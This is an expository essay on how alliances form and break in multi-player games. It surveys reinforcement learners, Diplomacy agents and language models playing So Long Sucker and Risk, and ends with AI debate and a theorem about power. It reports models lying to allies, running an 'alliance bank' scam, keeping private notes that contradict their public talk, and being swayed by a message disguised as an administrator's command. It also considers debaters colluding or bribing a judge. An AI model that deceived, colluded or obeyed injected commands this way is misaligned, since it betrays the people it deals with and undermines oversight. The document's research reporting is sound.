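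Meta's program Cicero played Diplomacy in an online league in 2022 and finished in the top 10 per cent of participants who played more than one game. It combined a language model with a separate planning system. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) cites a later analysis that attributed Cicero's success mainly to strategy rather than communication. Meta also built Diplodocus for a version of the game without talking. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), professional players recall that Diplodocus used bold moves to signal its preferred alliance. In one game it moved into an Austrian home centre early, which players often regard as an act of war, and finished in a very strong position.

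### Alliances that learning programs miss

Hughes and colleagues asked whether ordinary learning programs would discover alliances without human examples. They define an alliance dilemma as a social dilemma that two players face when everyone else's strategies are fixed. Matching contains one. If Carol always calls "heads", Alice and Bob get the payoffs in the table, with Alice's listed first.

| | Bob calls "tails" | Bob calls "heads" |
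|---|---|---|
| **Alice calls "tails"** | ½, ½ | 0, ½ |
| **Alice calls "heads"** | ½, 0 | ⅓, ⅓ |

Alice and Bob do best as a pair by both calling "tails", which leaves Carol with nothing. In this example, calling "tails" is cooperating and calling "heads" is defecting. Let R be the payoff from mutual cooperation, P the payoff from mutual defection, S the payoff to a player who cooperates alone, and T the payoff to a player who defects alone. A social dilemma requires that

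R > P, R > S, and either T > R or P > S.

Hughes and colleagues call the condition T > R greed, because a player gains by betraying a cooperative partner. They call P > S fear, because a player who expects betrayal does better by defecting too. In Matching, R and T are both ½, P is ⅓ and S is 0, so the dilemma comes only from fear.

The learning programs in the study adjust their strategies in small steps towards whatever has been paying more. Against Carol, "heads" pays Alice the same as "tails" if Bob calls "tails", and ⅓ more if he calls "heads". Unless Alice and Bob start out cooperating, both therefore drift towards "heads" and end up with ⅓ each instead of ½.

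In another game, Odd One Out, a player whose call differs from the other two wins the whole prize. If Carol always calls "heads", both partners are tempted to call "tails", but if both do so, she wins and they get nothing. If they randomise separately, they do best by each calling "heads" three quarters of the time, which wins each of them ⅜ of the prize on average. Learning instead leads them to call "tails" every time and get nothing. With a shared coin, they could choose which of them calls "tails" and raise their expected share to ½ each.

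Hughes and colleagues generated 1,000 random three-player games to find out how common such dilemmas are. Each player had two actions, the rules treated all three players alike, and the payoffs added to 1. For every game, they tried 11 fixed strategies for one player and checked whether the other two faced a social dilemma. They found at least one dilemma in 54 per cent of the games. In 12 per cent, the dilemma was strict, meaning that mutual cooperation paid the pair more in total than one player exploiting the other. Dilemmas were more common when the third player was more predictable.

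The 54 per cent figure applies only to this small family of games. A game counted even if only one of the 11 strategies produced a dilemma. The third player also could not respond to the alliance. If Carol adapts, Alice and Bob can't keep winning Matching by always calling "tails", because she will start calling "tails" as well.

### Contracts in the Gifting game

Gifting gives the players more time to help or betray each other. Each of three players starts with five chips of their own colour. On each turn, a player must either give one of these chips to another player or discard it. Once the players have given away or discarded all their original chips, whoever holds the most chips wins a prize of 1, and tied winners share it.

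If all three players discard all their chips, they tie at zero and get ⅓ each. This is an equilibrium, since giving a chip away only helps a rival. But two players who exchange chips can tie for first and get ½ each. Either can do even better by accepting the other's chips and giving none back.

Hughes and colleagues trained three independent learners on this game. The learners soon stopped giving chips away, and every game became a three-way draw. The researchers then replaced one learner with a bot that copied one of the other players. That player learned to give chips to the bot, and the two of them shared the prize. The learners couldn't become reliable partners for each other, even though they could learn to cooperate with a partner that was already reliable.

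The next experiment added contracts. On every turn, each player could propose a contract by naming a partner and an action for each of them. If two players proposed the same contract, the game program made them carry it out. Two learners with access to contracts consistently formed an alliance against a third without access, and left it with nothing. When all three had access, they competed for partners. In 50 test games, players who signed more contracts tended to finish with more chips.

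Giving all three players contracts can't raise the average payoff, because the prize is still 1. The contracts replace an equal draw with a contest over who will be left out, as in the majority game.

Hughes and colleagues also tried contracts that players could break. A player had six turns to do what it had promised and lost 1 point, as much as the whole prize, if it failed. Early in training, the players acted almost at random and often broke their promises, so they would have learned to avoid contracts. The researchers therefore made players propose randomly chosen contracts with a probability of at least one half during training. The players first learned to sign deals in which both discarded their chips, and later ones in which both gave chips. They again formed two-player alliances, but exchanged fewer chips than under binding contracts.

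In both versions, the game, not the players, enforced the contracts. The experiments show that learners will use a commitment device if they have one, but not that they will build one or make each other's threats credible.

### Defending against thieves

Kretchmer and Crandall, in *Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Threats in Mixed-Motive Societies*, study the opposite problem: how players can learn to resist a hostile alliance that already exists. They use the Junior High Game, where players start with a popularity of 100 and try to become popular. In each round, a player divides its tokens among keeping them for defence, giving them to others and using them to steal popularity. Tokens from popular players have more effect.

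This game is mixed-motive, not constant-sum, since all the players can become more popular by giving to each other. Kretchmer and Crandall chose it partly for that reason, because in a zero-sum game like Diplomacy all the players eventually turn on one another.

The hostile players keep all their tokens in the first round, which protects them and lets them recognise each other. After that, they all attack the weakest player outside their group. They never need to talk, because they all choose the target by this same simple rule. Two such players can dominate eight others who fail to coordinate.

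Earlier agents had learned a costly defence. When trained alongside thieves, they kept about 90 per cent of their tokens, which almost always ruined the thieves but reduced the agents' own popularity from 100 to about 72 over 30 rounds. Kretchmer and Crandall tried to improve on this in three ways:

- *Fear.* Agents could judge how dangerous a group was from its past attacks, its strength, its growth and other agents' expressions of fear.
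- *Chat.* Agents could invite others into a group, announce how they would use their tokens, accuse attackers, say whom they feared, and agree or disagree.
- *Training partners.* Agents evolved in games with randomly chosen agents, with copies of themselves, or with a mixture of the two.

Combining these options gave 12 kinds of agent. Each evolved over 200 generations from a pool of 100 candidates, always in games with two thieves. For each kind, Kretchmer and Crandall then ran 100 games with eight agents and two thieves, and 100 with ten agents and no thieves. The table gives their results for agents without fear. A thief counts as defeated if its final popularity is below 5.

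| Training partners | Chat | Agents' popularity with thieves | Thieves defeated | Tokens kept with thieves | Agents' popularity without thieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 81 | 96% | 81% | 123 |
| Random | Yes | 85 | 99% | 80% | 119 |
| Copies | No | 149 | 93% | 44% | 283 |
| Copies | Yes | 181 | 97% | 34% | 265 |
| Mixture | No | 136 | 96% | 48% | 240 |
| Mixture | Yes | 153 | 98% | 45% | 226 |

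All of these agents usually defeated the thieves, but they differed mainly in how much they gave up to do so. Agents that evolved among random partners hoarded their tokens, while those that evolved among copies of themselves fought off the thieves and then went back to helping each other. Training with copies removes much of the temptation behind an alliance dilemma, because an agent that exploits its partners is exploiting copies of itself and gains nothing on average.

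Chat made the agents more popular in games with thieves, but not in games without them. Fear alone made no significant difference. It had a small positive effect when combined with chat, but only for agents that had evolved among random partners.

The agents were less successful against players who started out friendly and became dangerous later. Kretchmer and Crandall put five of the agents in games with five others designed to imitate human players. Everyone prospered in some of these games, but in others a few of the human-like agents became powerful and then destroyed the rest. The fear mechanism should have allowed the weaker players to act while a rival was still gaining power, but the agents never learned to use it that way because the thieves in training were hostile from the start.

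### Language models in a game of betrayal

Language models can discuss alliances in ordinary language, and researchers have begun to test them in games where alliances are useful but unsafe. lechmazur's *Multi-Agent Step Race Benchmark* describes a race in which three models talk in public and then secretly choose to advance 1, 3 or 5 steps. Players who choose the same number stay where they are. A player can therefore block a rival only by giving up its own move, and the third player benefits. Row's punishment in the game with a bystander has the same effect.

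John Nash and three colleagues designed So Long Sucker, an older game of this kind, in 1950. Four players place coloured chips on piles and capture piles. A player who runs out of chips needs help from another player to survive, but only one player can win. If the players care only about winning, the game is constant-sum.

*We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game*, a January 2026 report, describes 146 games between four different models and 16 in which Gemini 3 Flash played against copies of itself. A later report with the same title adds 605 games in which one person faced three models. The table shows how often each model won.

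| Model | Against models, 3 chips each | Against models, 5 chips each | Against models, 7 chips each | In games with a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 67% | 40% | 20% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9% | 40% | 70% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 19% | 15% | 0% | 9.4% |
| Kimi K2 | 5% | 5% | 10% | 3.5% |

Gemini did much better in the longer games. It often offered to keep an ally's chips safe in an "alliance bank", promised to return them later and then declared the bank closed. The models could also write private notes, and in 107 cases a model's notes contradicted what it was telling the others. When Gemini played against itself, it never mentioned a bank and instead arranged for the players to take turns.

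The reports conclude that Gemini cooperates with equals and exploits weaker players. That may be right, but four copies of one model also differ from a mixed group in other ways, such as the ideas they are likely to propose. The copies' average win rate of 25 per cent isn't evidence of fairness, because one of the four has to win each game.

The exact figures are also uncertain. The January report puts Gemini's win rate with seven chips at 90 per cent rather than 70. All the rates for that version are multiples of 10 per cent, so they could come from as few as ten games. Neither report says whether the other three models tried to combine against Gemini when it was ahead, but if they did, they rarely succeeded.

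The games with people provide clearer evidence about coalitions. The models weakened each other instead of combining against the human, who was the strongest player. Each human faced three models, yet the humans won 535 of the 605 games, or 88 per cent. When a model captured a pile and could eliminate another player's chip, it chose a model's chip 86 per cent of the time. Choosing at random among three opponents would give 67 per cent, and less once another model had been eliminated. The models targeted each other even though 92 per cent of their private notes mentioned the human.

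Gemini's fall from 70 per cent to 3.7 per cent isn't a like-for-like comparison. The models together won fewer than 12 per cent of the games in which Gemini won 3.7 per cent, so Gemini did about as well as a typical model, which would win about 4 per cent.

People also abandoned about nine tenths of the games they opened. The later report argues that this didn't inflate the human win rate, because almost everyone who stopped partway did so before any player had been eliminated. Some of them could still have been losing. The report also counts 698 games in total, although its figures of 146 and 605 add up to 751.

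### What negotiation is worth

*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and better-controlled study. It adapts the board game Risk for four players, who each try to capture two secretly assigned regions. Players see only the territories they own or border. They can negotiate in private and send troops to help each other, but no rule makes them keep their promises. The first player to capture both of their assigned regions wins, so a player who cares only about winning has no common interest with the other three taken together.

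The study covers more than 1,100 games and six models from the Gemini, Grok and GPT families. In one game, Yellow hid from Blue that their objectives conflicted and formed alliances with both Blue and Green. Yellow then persuaded Blue to attack Green. When Blue later betrayed Yellow, Yellow pretended to forgive Blue, accepted its help again, and then betrayed it to win on turn 17.

O'Neill and colleagues measured the value of alliances by changing one player at a time and keeping its three opponents the same. The unchanged player was a model drawn from the six.

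| Change to one player | Win rate | Difference from no change |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 22.2% | |
| Cannot negotiate | 12.3% | Significant |
| Told to deal with only one opponent | 16.7% | Not significant |
| Told to bargain harder | 30.9% | Significant |
| Told to seek more help from opponents | 30.9% | Significant |
| Told to deceive when necessary | 32.7% | Significant |

When one player couldn't negotiate but the other three could still make deals with each other, that player won little more than half as often. We would expect this from the theory of coalitions, although the player also lost the chance to learn about parts of the board it couldn't see.

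The instruction to deceive raised the share of negotiations with a deceptive message from 21 to 83 per cent and lowered the share of agreements the player kept from 71 to 62 per cent. The player did better because the other players hadn't changed. If all four received the same instruction, their average win rate could not rise, because only one player can win each game.

In 82 games, each against three models, human players won 41.5 per cent, compared with 22.0 per cent for the average model in the same positions. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 44.6 per cent, about as often as the humans. The models that lost heavily at So Long Sucker were mostly smaller or faster ones, so their losses may be weak evidence about stronger models. The humans promised to send troops to an opponent in about one in 16 deals, while the models did so in more than one in three. The humans kept their agreements about as often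 as the average model.

O'Neill and colleagues expect that self-play may not teach a program to handle opponents with different goals and weaknesses, because the best strategy depends so much on them. This problem arises because the guarantee for two-player constant-sum games doesn't extend to games with three or more players.

A program can gain from an opponent that isn't trying to help it. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) reports trial games of Liar's Poker between a trained program called Solly and two language models. One model's bids revealed a lot about its hand, which gave the other model an advantage. Solly was facing something like a coalition, although the two models had made no agreement.

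### Promises and growing powers in Diplomacy

Duffy and colleagues had language models play Diplomacy without special training. Each model they ranked played France in 20 games, while the same small model, Devstral-Small, controlled the other six powers. Larger models generally scored higher. OpenAI's o3 came first with about 41 points, Kimi K2 was close behind, and the weakest model scored 29.

The score adds together how long a power survives, how many supply centres it holds and how early it wins. The seven powers' scores don't have to add up to a constant, so a model playing for points isn't quite in a constant-sum game. In a separate test, more aggressive instructions raised Devstral-Small's wins as France from three in ten games to nine.

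To measure betrayal, Duffy and colleagues used one language model to find promises and another to check whether the player kept them in its next orders. They did this for four models over eight games each. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35 per cent of its promises and Kimi K2 broke 51 per cent. All four models broke most of their promises to support another power's units or join an attack, but fewer than half of their promises not to attack or interfere. Some of these broken promises may not be betrayals, because models often issued invalid orders. In a check of 50 sampled messages, the automated judges agreed only moderately.

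As a power grew, the other powers usually rated it as less friendly, and it came to see them as enemies too. This could be the beginning of a coalition against the strongest player, but Duffy and colleagues didn't test whether the weaker powers coordinated their attacks. All six weaker powers were also copies of the same model, so we can't tell from these games whether different weak models would have formed a coalition.

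Alliances may have held o3 back. When nobody could send messages, o3 scored about 3 points more than Kimi K2, a statistically significant lead. With messages allowed, the lead was less than 1 point and could have been due to chance. o3 stayed on good terms with the other players even when it was strong, and Duffy and colleagues suggest that it was reluctant to take territory from its allies.

Another test looked at how one player might break up a coalition. Every other power started out hostile to Turkey, which had one round of talks to change their minds. Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. A message disguised as an administrator's command shifted loyalties the most. The targets were all copies of Mistral-Small, so other models might be harder to fool. In So Long Sucker, people tried similar tricks on the models in 12 games, and none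 of the models obeyed.

### Debate as a two-player game

In 2018, the alignment researchers Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei deliberately used the two-player result when they proposed training AI systems through debate. Two systems argue about a question in short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the more truthful and useful information. One system's win is the other's loss, so the game between them is zero-sum. The researchers hoped that a judge who couldn't answer the whole question could still settle a dispute about one small step in the argument.

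The zero-sum design gives each system a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The two can't both gain by agreeing to overlook each other's lies, since their chances of winning add up to 1. They also can't enforce silence through threats, for the same reasons that threats fail in any two-player constant-sum game. This remains true over many debates if the systems care only about the verdicts.

That condition may not hold. For instance, if both systems want the judge to approve a particular plan, they have a common interest, and one might let the other win to get the plan approved. A system that could bribe or threaten the judge would also make the judge a third player.

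Even a perfectly zero-sum debate doesn't guarantee a true answer. The minimax theorem guarantees each system a minimum chance of winning, which it might achieve by misleading the judge. So the proposal must also assume that the systems play well and that telling a convincing lie is harder than exposing one.

### How much power there is to share

A theorem by Jacob Stavrianos and Alex Turner, published on the Alignment Forum in 2021, applies to constant-sum games with any number of players. In the theorem, when goals are known, a player's power is the highest expected payoff it could get by changing only its own strategy. The full definition also averages over the goals the player might have.

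If the payoffs always add up to c, then the players' powers add up to at least c, and to exactly c only in a Nash equilibrium. This follows from the argument about best replies that Cai and colleagues use for games made of pairwise contests, with c in place of zero.

In Matching, if Alice and Bob call "heads" and Carol calls "tails", Alice and Bob get ½ each and can't do better alone. Carol gets nothing but could get ⅓ by switching to "heads". The three powers are ½, ½ and ⅓, which add up to 4/3. Once Carol switches, everyone gets ⅓, nobody can gain by switching alone, and the powers add up to 1. When players make mistakes, others have unused opportunities, which disappear as everyone learns to play well. A player can have more power in one equilibrium of a game than in another only if some other player has less.

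Both conclusions require that the players' utilities can be added together and always sum to the same total. If AI systems and people could all benefit from the same improvement, one side's power could grow without reducing the other's.

The theorem also covers only one player changing strategy at a time. When all three players in Matching call "heads", each has a power of ⅓. But Alice and Bob could switch to "tails" together and get ½ each.
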